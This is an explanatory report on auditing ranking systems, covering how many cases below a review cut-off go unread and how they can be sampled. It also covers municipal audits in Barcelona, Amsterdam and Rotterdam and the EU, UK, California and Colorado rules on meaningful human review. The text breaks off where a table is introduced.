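Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that results from reviewed cases alone cannot put any useful limit on the number missed. Two agencies could have identical review results and 800 unread cases each, yet none of the unread cases might need action at the first agency while all of them do at the second. Any method that uses only the review results must give both agencies the same upper limit, which has to be at least 800 to be correct for the second.

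The proof does not depend on the quality of the ranking. An agency could get a lower limit by assuming that cases become steadily less likely to need action as the score falls, but the audit would then assume that the ranking works, which is what it is meant to check.

The simplest alternative is to choose unread files at random and review them properly. Lawyers who search large document collections already do this and call it elusion sampling. Suppose there are *N₀* unread cases and the agency checks *n* of them without finding one that needs action. It can then rule out *m* or more missed cases with 95% confidence if

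*n ≥ N₀ × (1 − 0.05^(1/m))*

Here, 95% confidence means that if the agency had missed *m* or more cases, it would get a clean result at most 5% of the time. Reaching that confidence takes at most about three times *N₀/m* checks.

The table applies the formula to the 800 unread cases, at the usual 30 minutes per review.

| Missed cases the agency wants to rule out | Random checks, all clean | Reviewer hours |
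|---|---|---|
| 30 or more | 77 | 38.5 |
| 16 or more | 137 | 68.5 |
| 8 or more | 250 | 125 |
| 4 or more | 422 | 211 |
| 1 or more | 760 | 380 |

The agency has only 100 hours for all its reviews in the period. Ruling out eight or more missed cases would take longer than that, and ruling out even one would mean reading nearly every file.

A cleverer procedure could save some of these hours but not most of them. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that any valid audit needs a number of checks on the order of *N₀/m*. Suppose an audit opens *T* files and finds nothing. If *m* cases had been hidden at random among the unread files, the chance of the audit opening one of them would be at most *T × m/N₀*, so a clean result is weak evidence unless *T* is a fair fraction of *N₀/m*. To rule out eight cases among 800 at 95% confidence, and to succeed 95% of the time when there is nothing to find,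 an audit must open at least 90 unread files on average. This holds even if the auditors use what they find in each file to choose the next and also reread every case above the cut-off.

In the worked example, 80 random checks would take 40 hours and have about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the 30 missed cases. On average, they would find three. If the agency found three, its best estimate would be that it had missed 30, but it could say with 95% confidence only that it had missed no more than about 73. A modest audit is therefore much better at showing that a ranking misses people than at measuring how many.

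In a larger collection, the upper limit on missed items also rises quickly when auditors find a few relevant ones in their sample. In one of Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's examples, a filter excludes 70,000 sentences and auditors check 300 of them. If none is relevant, the auditors can be 97.5% confident that the filter missed at most 853 relevant sentences. Finding one relevant sentence raises that limit to 1,287, and finding two raises it to 1,668.

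The audit sample need not grow in proportion to the number of unread cases, which helps large organisations. If staff check a random sample of about 299 unread cases and find none that need action, they can be 95% confident that no more than 1% of the unread cases do, however many there are. But when few cases need action, even a small percentage of missed cases can be a large share of them. If 1% of all cases need action, and an audit shows that missed cases make up no more than 0.5% of the total, the ranking may still have missed half of the cases that need action.

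### Making the checks cheaper and more reliable

The agency could spread the work by making 20 random checks in each of four periods, which would take ten hours a period. If the model, the cut-off and the kinds of cases stayed the same, it could combine the results. It would still have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missed case, but it would have to wait four periods for the combined result.

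The agency could also check more of the files just below the cut-off, where missed cases are more common. In the worked example, 18 of the 30 missed cases are among the next 200 files and 12 are among the last 600. If the agency took 50 of its 80 checks from the next 200 and 30 from the last 600, it would expect to find about five missed cases instead of three. It would then have to weight the two results by the size of each group. Taking all 80 checks from the next 200 would find about seven, but the agency would learn nothing about the last 600, where a software fault might have put a very serious case.

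Auditors can miss cases too. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari correct for this by dividing their limit by the share of cases that the auditors can be relied on to recognise. If the agency's auditors recognise only 80%, as its ordinary reviewers do, they need about 312 clean checks instead of 250 to rule out eight missed cases, which would take 156 hours.

The agency must also settle on the model and the cut-off before it looks at the results. If it finds three missed cases and lowers the cut-off to include them, it has to test the new cut-off on a new sample, because it chose that cut-off to suit the old one.

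To calculate the ranking's recall, the auditors also need to know how many cases above the cut-off needed action. The reviewers' count is too low, since they recognised only 56 of the 70 that did. If the auditors combined that count with an accurate estimate of 30 cases missed by the ranking, they would calculate its recall as 65% instead of 70%. They can correct this by having someone reread a random sample of the reviewed cases as well.

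A check can establish more in some fields than in others. A second recruiter who reads a rejected application can judge only whether the candidate deserved an interview. A welfare agency can often establish the facts, but it may need bank statements or a home visit. Of the 80 randomly chosen claimants in the worked example, about 77 would go through this despite having done nothing wrong. An agency can reduce the intrusion by starting with information it already holds and contacting people only when something in it looks wrong.

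### Barcelona's undocumented searches

An auditor needs a list of unread cases to draw a random sample of them. Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, did not have one. Its employment service uses TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform, to find registered jobseekers for employers. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited the service using about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from September 2017 to September 2022.

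The audit divides the process into seven stages. An employer submits a vacancy, and the agency assigns it to an analyst. The analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords, then searches the platform, which returns the matching profiles. The analyst chooses a shortlist from these profiles, and the employer interviews people and makes the final decision.

The agency kept no record of the keywords or filters that analysts used, so nobody can repeat an old search to see whom it missed. The available filters included sex and age. The agency also did not record which candidates a search had left out or why an analyst had excluded someone from the shortlist, and it did not systematically find out what employers did with the shortlists. The vendor did not tell the agency or the auditors how TalentClue matches and ranks candidates.

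The surviving records still showed gaps between women and men in shortlisting. For vacancies paying €15,000 to €24,000, analysts shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men. For full-time jobs, the rates were 9.00% and 11.87%. An audit that compared only registrations and hires would have missed these gaps, because women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant.

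The data included no one aged 55 or over, although this age group made up 15.6% of the city's workforce. They may never have registered, searches may have excluded them, or someone may have removed their records when preparing the data. Galdón-Clavell counts even the last possibility as a finding about the system. This is fair, because an agency cannot defend its selections if it cannot tell whether it lost a whole age group's applications or only their records.

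The differences between men and women are harder to interpret. The data had no information on qualifications, skills or experience, so the audit could not compare equally qualified candidates. It also could not separate the effects of who registered, how the platform filtered them and what the analysts chose. The gap in shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022, but the overall shortlisting rate fell by half over the same period. Audits in those two years would have reached very different conclusions, and the records do not show why the gap narrowed.

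Galdón-Clavell recommends that agencies document their search terms, standardise the names of occupations and record how analysts intervene. Contracts for purchased platforms should require access to documentation, evaluation results and operational data. These measures would let the next auditor find out what the analysts had searched for, though they would not by themselves make the selections fair.

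### Amsterdam's careful test and Rotterdam's missing one

Amsterdam kept much better records and tested its model, Smart Check, before using it. Smart Check assessed new applications for welfare benefits and flagged those that seemed to deserve an investigation. It used 15 pieces of information about each applicant and flagged anyone with a score above 0.56. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, spent eight months analysing the model.

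The city had trained the model on past investigations, so the training data suffered from selective labels. More than half of the applications in that data were labeled as deserving an investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population.

Before the model affected anyone, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then investigated the flagged applications again, with no consequences for the applicants. They found that the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city reweighted the cases in the training data, and most of this difference disappeared.

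These re-investigations mainly tested the flags. According to Lighthouse Reports, the city counted an unflagged application as a correct result if its caseworkers had also seen no need to investigate. This comparison would not show a problem that both the model and a caseworker missed.

The choice of measure also determines how much an auditor has to know about unflagged people. In one set of the city's results for the original model, 33% of the flags on non-Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 40% of those on Dutch applicants, so by that measure the model disadvantaged Dutch applicants. But the model flagged 44% of the non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones. An auditor can calculate the first two figures from the flagged applications alone, but calculating the other two also requires knowing how many unflagged applicants had done nothing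 wrong.

The city chose a third measure, the number of wrong flags as a share of everyone in the group, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure also requires results only for the people flagged. It is a sensible way to assess the harm done by investigations, but it does not count missed cases.

The model then failed in a live pilot in mid-2023. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It was supposed to reduce investigations and raise the share that were justified, but investigations increased and the share that found a problem barely changed. Lighthouse Reports suggests the cut-off was too low for the real population, which would explain the extra investigations but not the reversed bias. In November 2023 the city announced it would shelve the project.

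According to the Pulitzer Center, Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the pilot, had believed that promising early results vindicated the approach. That was a reasonable conclusion, so the pilot was worth running. The pilot's main flaw was that the model completely replaced the caseworkers' initial screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. If the city had left a random share of applications to the caseworkers, it could have seen whether they were making the same mistakes as the model in the same months.

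Ordinary benefits staff handled the unflagged applications and could still refer one for investigation, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry. They could therefore catch a case that the model had missed, although they might have been slower to suspect an application it had cleared.

The entry also states that the model is better than staff at identifying applications worth investigating, and that it treats most groups more equally than the old process did. The entry lists Smart Check as no longer in use, but it still included both claims after its last update in September 2025, almost two years after the pilot had contradicted them. A public register therefore cannot replace the results of an audit.

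Rotterdam also used a model to select people on welfare for investigation. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) describe how the journalists obtained the model through an information request and tested it on anonymised data about residents, varying the risk indicators. This kind of test can show which characteristics raise a person's score, but not how many incorrect benefit payments the model missed, because that depends on facts about people the city never investigated.

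### Random checks and targeted checks

Most cases picked at random turn out to be fine, so auditors may prefer to pick suspicious ones. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes a way to do this. The method scores each candidate twice, once as they are and once with characteristics such as sex, race and age set to those of the favoured group. A candidate is "harmed" if the model rejects the real version but would accept the altered one. Auditors then start with the decisions where the two scores differ most.

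In the main test, auditors who followed this order would find half of the harmed candidates in the first 1% of decisions. They would need to review 32% to find as many if they chose people by group membership. But the method's advantage shrinks as auditors try to find the rest. They would have to review 34% of decisions to find 80% of the harmed candidates, and 54% to find 90%.

These figures are less informative about hiring than they seem, because Barach had no access to a real recruitment system. The main test instead used census data on income, with a high income standing in for a successful application. A second test used data on reoffending, and Barach trained the models for both. Auditors can also use the two scores to identify exactly which rejections would change. These made up only 0.9% of decisions in the main test, so auditors could list them all.

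The definition of harm is a more serious limitation. The method finds people whom the model rejected because of the listed characteristics, but it would miss someone whose qualifications the software misread. Even education and working hours, which Barach treats as legitimate qualifications, accounted for some of the difference between groups. Correcting every flagged decision raised women's selection rate from 8% of men's to 45%, still well below the 80% that US regulators use as a rule of thumb.

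Targeting can also help auditors who have too much to read. In *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias*, Arslan (2026) simulated a disaster in which patients compete for hospital beds. The patients came in pairs that had the same medical needs but differed in nationality, religion or another irrelevant characteristic. All the decision-makers and auditors were copies of a language model, GPT-4o-mini.

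When the auditors had enough capacity, they reviewed every case of unequal treatment and caught 81.6% of them. When they could review only one decision per time step, they reviewed 65.6% of these cases and caught 85.7% of those they reviewed. The two catch rates do not differ significantly, so the overloaded auditors missed more cases because they left some unreviewed, not because they judged less well.

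Human auditors might do worse than the language model when the queue is long. The patent examiners with fewer hours did less searching and granted more weak patents, whereas each copy of the model could give a case the same attention however long the queue was. The simulation runs with separate auditors also produced only 70 unequal outcomes, too few to rule out a moderate change in judgement.

Arslan then put riskier decisions at the front of the audit queue, namely refusals and decisions whose stated reasons mentioned a characteristic such as religion. With no extra capacity, the auditors now reached 91.7% of the cases of unequal treatment. The share they caught rose from 56.2% to 79.2%, though this increase could be due to chance. A decision that unfairly treated someone less well but was explained in neutral language would still be at the back of the queue.

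A targeted queue is also a ranking with a cut-off, so it leaves its own unreviewed cases. If an agency spends most of its audit hours following up suspicious cases, it should keep some for random checks. Only the random checks let it estimate how many cases its idea of "suspicious" misses. It also has to keep the two sets of results separate, because adding hits from the targeted checks to the random sample would exaggerate the number missed.

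### The records an auditor needs

An organisation has to save most of the evidence for these audits while it is making the decisions, whatever records the law requires. The table lists what an auditor would need for each round of reviews.

| Record | What it allows an auditor to do |
|---|---|
| Every case in the round, including the unread ones | Draw a random sample from below the cut-off |
| Model version and the data it used | Reproduce a score and see whether results changed after an update |
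| Score and position that staff saw | Test whether reviewers noticed wrong scores |
| Cut-off and staffing on that day | Tell whether a low score or a shortage of staff left a case unread |
| Time spent on the case | Compare the actual depth of review with the required depth |
| Material the reviewer opened | Check whether the reviewer went beyond the score or summary |
| Decision and reasons, for acceptances as well as overrides | Compare how reviewers justified agreeing and disagreeing with the model |
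| Why someone reviewed the case: its rank, a random check or a complaint | Keep random results separate from the others |

Staffing is the easiest of these to forget, because it is not a fact about any one case. If two of an agency's four reviewers are ill, the cut-off might move from 200th place to 100th. The file of the person ranked 150th would contain the same score as on any other day, with no record of why nobody opened it.

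Records of how long reviewers spent on a case and which documents they opened can mislead. A reviewer can leave a file open during lunch, and an experienced one may find the decisive page in two minutes. Staff who know that managers watch these figures may also open documents without reading them. The figures are more useful for finding impossible workloads, such as an average of 1.2 seconds per decision, than for judging individuals.

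When Amsterdam repeated parts of its analysis for Lighthouse Reports, it could not recreate the original split between training and test data, and some results differed from those in its published bias report. The overall findings stayed the same, but an applicant disputing a particular score would need the exact version that produced it.

Keeping detailed files on people whom nobody investigated also creates a privacy risk. Data protection law prevented Amsterdam from giving journalists its applicants' records, so the city ran their tests on its own computers and gave them the totals. The journalists had to trust that the city reported the numbers honestly, although the results largely matched its unpublished internal reports. An auditor with a legal right to inspect the files would not have to rely on the city's numbers.

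## When the law treats human review as real

An employer's duties to explain a rejection, keep records of it or offer a second look often depend on whether the law regards the decision as automated. Some of these duties may not apply if the employer can show that a person was really involved. Laws differ in how much that person has to do, and all of them are hard to apply to rankings, because the same recruiter may study one application closely and never open the next.

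Suppose 500 people apply for a job. Software ranks them, and a recruiter who can see the scores reads the top 50 applications for ten minutes each. The recruiter invites six people to an interview, and the employer rejects the rest, including 450 whose applications nobody has read.

### The European Union

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without any human intervention as an example. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. An employer that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

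The word "solely" could make this right easy to avoid, because an employer could pay someone to click "confirm" on every rejection. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, such token involvement doesn't count. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The recruiter in the example may well meet this standard for the top 50, but not for the other 450.

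A 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice makes it less convincing for the employer to argue that a person did decide about the 450, by choosing to stop reading after 50. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked how SCHUFA had scored her, and SCHUFA argued that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the lender might be unable to explain the score, and the agency, which could explain it, would have no duty to.

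By the same reasoning, the ranking was the decision for the 450, because nothing else separated them from the top 50. It could also be the decision for some of the 50 if the recruiter mostly followed the scores. But the SCHUFA case involved two separate companies, so a court would have to extend the ruling to cover an employer that ranks applicants with its own software. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court added that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A company that wants to withhold trade secrets must let a regulator or court weigh the competing interests.

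The EU's AI Act sets rules for human involvement mainly through design and staffing. It classes software that filters job applications as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to build such systems so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias and override the output. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for recruitment systems.

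Neither article requires anyone to read each application. An employer could appoint a trained person to monitor the ranking and have no one open any of the 450 files.

### The United Kingdom

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics.

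The Act also lets organisations automate more decisions than before, with tighter limits where they use specially protected data, such as health records. They must tell people about a significant automated decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. The 450 applicants' complaint would therefore be that the employer treated their rejections as human decisions and withheld these safeguards. They would usually have no complaint about the use of software to reject them.

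They would have a good case. The ICO expects employers to involve people consistently within a hiring stage, and this employer involved them for only one applicant in ten. To comply, it could have someone read all 500 applications, or accept that its software rejects most applicants and offer those applicants the safeguards.

### California's three-part test

California's regulations take effect on 1 January 2027. They apply only if software makes a significant decision without human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

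The recruiter could pass this test for the top 50, but the first part is harder than it looks, because a recruiter can hardly interpret a match score without knowing what goes into it. An employer that wants to rely on the test would need to train recruiters in how the particular product works.

Nobody did any of these things for the other 450, so if each rejection counts as a decision, the software made 450 decisions alone. The employer's best argument is that it made one decision, to fill one post, and that a qualified recruiter was involved in it. This seems strained, because the recruiter analysed no information about most of the rejected applicants.

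Even then, those applicants might not get a human review. California generally requires businesses to let people opt out of an automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it. According to Zweifel-Keegan, this duty does not apply to software that an employer uses solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job, if it works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The applicants would still have a right to notice before the employer used the software, and could ask how it had processed their information.

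California's rules also exempt many smaller employers. They apply only to a business that has annual revenue of about $28 million or more, processes the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which also takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers far more decisions. It applies to software whose output people use to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about someone's access to employment, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services. It covers organisations of any size, including nonprofits.

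This law can cover the software even when a recruiter is involved. Coverage depends on whether the software's output "materially influences" the decision, which means that it affects the outcome and is more than a de minimis (negligible) factor. The statute lists ranking, scoring and constraining as examples of such influence.

A rejected applicant can rarely prove what influenced a recruiter. The statute lets the state's attorney general write presumptions into the rules, and the attorney general adopted rules on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the main presumption: if software produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person, and the deployer reviews that output before or during the decision, the rules presume that the output materially influenced the outcome. The employer then has to show that it did not.

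In a hiring example in the adopted rules, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each candidate's score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. If the manager hires the first person on the ranked list without looking at anything else, the employer cannot rebut the presumption.

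The attorney general had considered two versions of the test, which the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set out for comment in August. Under the first, an output was negligible only if its effect was trifling, trivial or incidental. Under the second, it could be negligible if other, independent factors played a significantly larger role. If the recruiter relied mainly on the application but used the score to settle close cases, the score would be more than negligible under the first version, but the employer might be able to treat it as negligible under the second. Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, also judged the second version easier for companies to satisfy.

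The second version was chosen, which Crenshaw (2026) welcomed in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation. Staney's list of evidence from the adopted rules closely follows that version but adds whether the reviewer had enough time. The table applies the list to the example.

| Evidence an employer can offer | The 50 applications the recruiter read | The other 450 |
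|---|---|---|
| Independent analysis of substantial information other than the score | Yes, if the recruiter assessed the application itself | None |
| The time reasonably necessary for that analysis | Ten minutes each, which may be enough for a short application | None |
| Authority to carry out an independent review | Yes, if the recruiter was free to reject high scorers | Perhaps, but the recruiter did not use it |
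| Expertise in the subject | Depends on the recruiter and the job | Makes no difference, because nobody applied it |
| A decision that departs from the output | For example, rejecting the top-ranked applicant | None, because every rejection matches a low rank |

The time requirement is the most unusual on the list. An employer that gave its recruiter one hour to review 50 applications would have to explain why 72 seconds each was enough. Cigna's doctors would have struggled to meet this standard.

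A reviewer's departure from the software's output in one case is little evidence of how they decided others. If a recruiter rejected a candidate the software recommended, it is reasonable to conclude that the recommendation did not cause that rejection, but the recruiter may still have relied on the software in other decisions.

### The 450 under Colorado law

An employer might argue that the presumption does not cover the unread applications, because nobody looked at those applicants' scores. The August draft would have ruled out this argument, since it also covered output that an organisation used to screen the information reaching the decision-maker. The adopted wording that Staney quotes refers to output "reviewed by the Deployer". The deployer is the employer as a whole, so a regulator could say that the employer reviewed the ranking by using it to choose 50 applications.

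The employer would still be in difficulty if that argument failed. The presumption only settles who has to prove what, and the attorney general could prove directly that the ranking influenced the outcome, because the software placed these people below 50th and the employer rejected them for that reason alone.

An employer could also argue that it applied a fixed cut-off. Crenshaw notes that consistently applied hard cut-offs counted as evidence against material influence under the October draft, and that the August notice gave a minimum grade average as an example. An employer that rejects every applicant without a nursing licence could show that the missing licence decided the matter, whatever the software predicted. Reading only the top 50 applications is different because the software determines which applications are in the top 50.

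Companies have also argued that sorting files is merely administrative. SIFMA (2026), which represents the securities industry, asked the state to recognise that "automated out-sorting for human review" does not materially influence a decision. This is reasonable for some systems, such as bank software that approves most customers and sends the doubtful ones to staff who examine them properly. The doubtful customers get more human attention, and the others get what they wanted. But in hiring, applicants who are not sent for human review do not get the job.

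The statute excludes routine decisions such as administrative routing, customer service triage and workflow management, unless they materially influence someone's selection or access. It also excludes tools that an individual uses solely to organise, summarise or route information for human review of administrative processing. These exclusions probably cover software that an employer uses to sort applications by department, but the employer could not fairly describe a ranking as routing if nobody would read nine tenths of the applications.

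The Colorado law is less likely to cover other two-stage decisions. It excludes fraud prevention technology from its definition of consequential decisions, so it might not cover a score like Amsterdam's that selects benefit claims for investigation. Child protection is not on its list of covered fields. Health insurers and other organisations covered by the federal health privacy law are also exempt from most of its duties, except when they make employment decisions. Its rules on human review would therefore give little help to a patient whose insurer denied a claim the way Cigna did.

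### What a rejected applicant receives

An employer in Colorado must announce that it uses the software, and a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, the employer must describe the decision and the software's role in plain language, and explain the applicant's rights. On request, it must also name the product, its version and its developer, and list the kinds and sources of personal data used, as far as the developer has supplied that information.

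Under the Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the letter would describe the role of any human reviewers and give the principal reasons for the outcome. A reference to the employer's "internal standards" would not be specific enough. If a score was one of the principal reasons, the letter would have to include it and identify the personal data behind it. An employer that could not explain how the software had influenced the decision would break the law.

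One of the draft's examples is close to the case of the 450. An employer uses software to choose 10 of 87 applicants to interview and sends notices to the other 77. The notices satisfy a federal law on consumer reports, but they must also explain the applicants' rights under the Colorado law. The state evidently considered not getting an interview an adverse outcome, even though the employer had not yet chosen whom to hire.

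A letter to the applicant ranked 300th might therefore give the score and the main facts that lowered it without revealing that the employer could review only 50 applicants. The draft does not list review capacity among the things an employer must disclose, although it would be hard to explain the software's role fully without mentioning it. An applicant told only that they scored 61 out of 100 cannot tell whether they fell short of a standard or the recruiter ran out of time.

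The applicant can also correct inaccurate personal data, but not a prediction or score, and can ask for a human review. For the 450, this could be the first time anyone reads their application. The Colorado General Assembly requires the reviewer to consider the available primary evidence, have relevant training and authority to override the decision, and understand the output's intended use, limitations and main factors. The reviewer also must not "default to the system output".

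Staney reports that under the adopted rules, the employer must confirm a request for review within 10 days and complete the review within 45. The rules prohibit AI from assisting in the review. The employer has 15 days to answer a request for more information about the software.

The main weakness of the review right is that it applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If a fifth of the 450 asked for a review, the recruiter would have 90 more applications to read. At ten minutes each, they would take 15 hours, almost twice as long as the original reading. An employer that bought the software to save reading time will be tempted to call the reviews unreasonable. According to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*, the August draft reversed the presumption about reasonableness for severe and irreversible denials of basic human needs,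 a category that seems unlikely to include a missed job interview.

Employers must also keep, for three years, whatever records are reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance, such as software versions and logs of changes. The statute does not specifically require a list of the unread cases or a note of how many reviewers were working that day. An employer preparing to rebut the presumption has good reason to record how the recruiter assessed the top 50, but much less reason to keep useful evidence about the applicants nobody assessed.

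### Objections from business and consumer groups

The US Chamber objected mainly to a condition in the August and October drafts that applied the presumption when the tool's output was consistent with the final decision. Crenshaw argued that this confused correlation with causation, because the presumption would apply even when a trained reviewer had independently reached the same conclusion as an accurate tool. On this argument, the rule would penalise accuracy and discourage companies from paying for human review.

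Crenshaw is right that agreement does not prove influence, as the VioGén example showed. But the employer can rebut the presumption, and it is in a much better position than the applicant to show how the recruiter worked. The objection also does not apply to the 450, because no reviewer reached any conclusion about them.

The adopted wording that Staney quotes does not require the decision to be consistent with the output. The presumption depends on whether the employer reviewed the output, and a decision that departs from it is part of the evidence the employer can offer in reply. If this reading is right, the Chamber removed the trigger it disliked but ended up with a presumption that applies more widely.

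The Chamber also wanted the state to exclude tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, such as eligibility thresholds. It opposed giving applicants their final rank or score, because competitors or fraudsters might use scores to work out how a model operates. Crenshaw proposed disclosing the categories of data behind a score instead. In a ranked selection, those categories would not help an applicant much, because "employment history" and "education" describe the inputs for all 500 applicants, and only the rank explains why the recruiter read some applications and not others.

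Crenshaw said that the statute requires only a trained human reviewer with authority to override the decision, and that the draft rules went further. But the statute also requires, among other things, that the reviewer consider the primary evidence and not default to the software's output. The Chamber made a stronger point about practicality when it objected to a 15-day limit for listing every third party that holds relevant data the employer lacks, since a large employer may buy information through several intermediaries.

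CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, objected that Colorado's law is too broad because a "non-de minimis factor" is a far lower threshold than California's requirement that software replace or substantially replace human decision-making. For example, if the recruiter carefully read all 500 applications with the scores visible, California's rules would not apply, but a Colorado employer would still have to rebut the presumption. A company that hires in both states would probably find it simplest to record its reviews to Colorado's standard.

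Consumer groups thought the draft rules were too weak. EPIC, a privacy organisation, submitted comments in October with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay. EPIC's counsel, Kara Williams, testified that many of the rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility for harm. According to EPIC, the three groups had asked for risk assessments before deployment, a clearer definition of "adverse outcome", and clear limits on companies' right to correct a violation before enforcement. They made these requests before the state published its draft.

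Two of those requests would matter for the 450: a clear definition of an adverse outcome and a risk assessment. An employer might leave unread applications open indefinitely and say that it had never decided about them, so the 30 days for sending a letter had not begun. A clear definition could prevent this. The statute does not require a risk assessment, but one could examine the ranking and the number of review places together before anyone applied, whereas letters to individuals show one result at a time.

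### Adopted rules and suspended enforcement

Only the attorney general can enforce the new law's duties, though applicants can still sue under existing discrimination law. Fines can reach $20,000 per violation, according to the National Law Review. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to correct a violation that can be corrected, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. A company that sent no letters to its 450 rejected applicants might therefore avoid a penalty by sending them late.

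The state legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for enforcement in the first financial year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an additional full-time employee. From 2028, the attorney general must report to the legislature each year on the number of cases brought and the opportunities given to correct violations. Those figures should show whether anyone is checking employers' claims about human review.

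For now, the state cannot enforce the law. On 9 April 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged Colorado's 2024 AI law on free speech grounds. The attorney general agreed on 27 April to suspend enforcement, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. The legislature then replaced the 2024 law with the current one, which the governor signed on 14 May, but the lawsuit continued. Staney wrote on 3 December that a court order still blocks enforcement until two weeks after the judge's decision, and that the rules had been adopted but were not yet final.

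The law is still due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The Chamber had asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations, and objected that the attorney general had promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Employers must prepare for the January date without knowing when the state will be able to enforce the law. If the judge rules for Colorado, they could have as little as two weeks before enforcement begins.

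## How a person can challenge a ranking

To use a legal right to contest a ranking, a person must learn that software ranked them, find out where they ranked and why, correct any wrong facts, get someone to look at the case again, and obtain a worthwhile remedy if the challenge succeeds.

Suppose the 1,000 cases in the worked example are applications to a city's hardship fund, so a high rank is an advantage. As before, staff have 100 hours and read the top 200 files, spending 30 minutes on each. The fund turns down the other 800 people without reading their files. One of them ranked 230th with a score of 62 out of 100, while the person in 200th place scored 64.

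### Learning that there was a ranking

A refusal letter can look the same whether someone spent half an hour on the file or nobody opened it. Unless the fund has to mention the software, the applicant in 230th place has little reason to suspect that a ranking determined the outcome.

Even a person who knows about the score may wait years for an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (CJEU, 2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her as not creditworthy. In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the credit agency had not explained the assessment properly. More than five years later, the EU's Court of Justice was still clarifying what the explanation had to contain. The Vienna court that referred the case said the information the agency had given her suggested that her credit was very good.

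Some people never receive a refusal they could challenge. A child whose referral falls below the cut-off does not know that anyone made it, and the parents have no reason to complain. The same is true of a patient whom a hospital's score kept out of a care programme, or a jobseeker whom a search filter in Barcelona removed from a list. Only someone else, such as a regulator or an auditor who checks unread cases, can challenge these outcomes.

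### What a score of 62 leaves out

*Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) points out that a selection with a limited number of places has no fixed pass mark. If there are *k* places, the threshold is whatever score the *k*-th highest applicant happened to get. For the hardship fund, this means:

*staff read a file if its score ≥ the k-th highest score, where k = staff hours ÷ hours per review*

Under this rule, whether staff read a file depends on staff hours and the other applicants as well as the applicant's own score. With 15 more staff hours, the fund could have read 230 files, and a score of 62 would have been enough. A 62 would also have been enough if 30 of the people ahead had applied a month later.

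A score, a place in the ranking and a position above the cut-off may each need a separate explanation. *RankSHAP* (2024) describes a method called ShaRP that explains each one separately. For example, having no children might lower an applicant's score by ten points without lowering their place, if nobody else in the round had children either.

Most earlier work explained a case's place in a ranking by the facts in its record. *The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions* (2026) instead examines how the ranking depends on the settings of the formula. An applicant whose income is recorded correctly may still want to know how heavily the fund weighted income, because someone at the fund or the developer chose that weight.

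Small differences matter most where many cases have similar scores, which Campbell and Moskovitch (2026), in *Local Stability of Rankings*, call a dense region. In their invented ranking of computer science departments, the top department would drop to third if it had four fewer publications in one field, but to fourth only if it had 17 fewer. The first three departments are close together, and the fourth is far behind. In the hardship fund, the applicant is 30 places from the cut-off but only two points away. If the cut-off falls in a dense region, an outdated record or a rounding error can decide who gets a review.

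### A letter that would help

The fund could send the applicant the information in this table.

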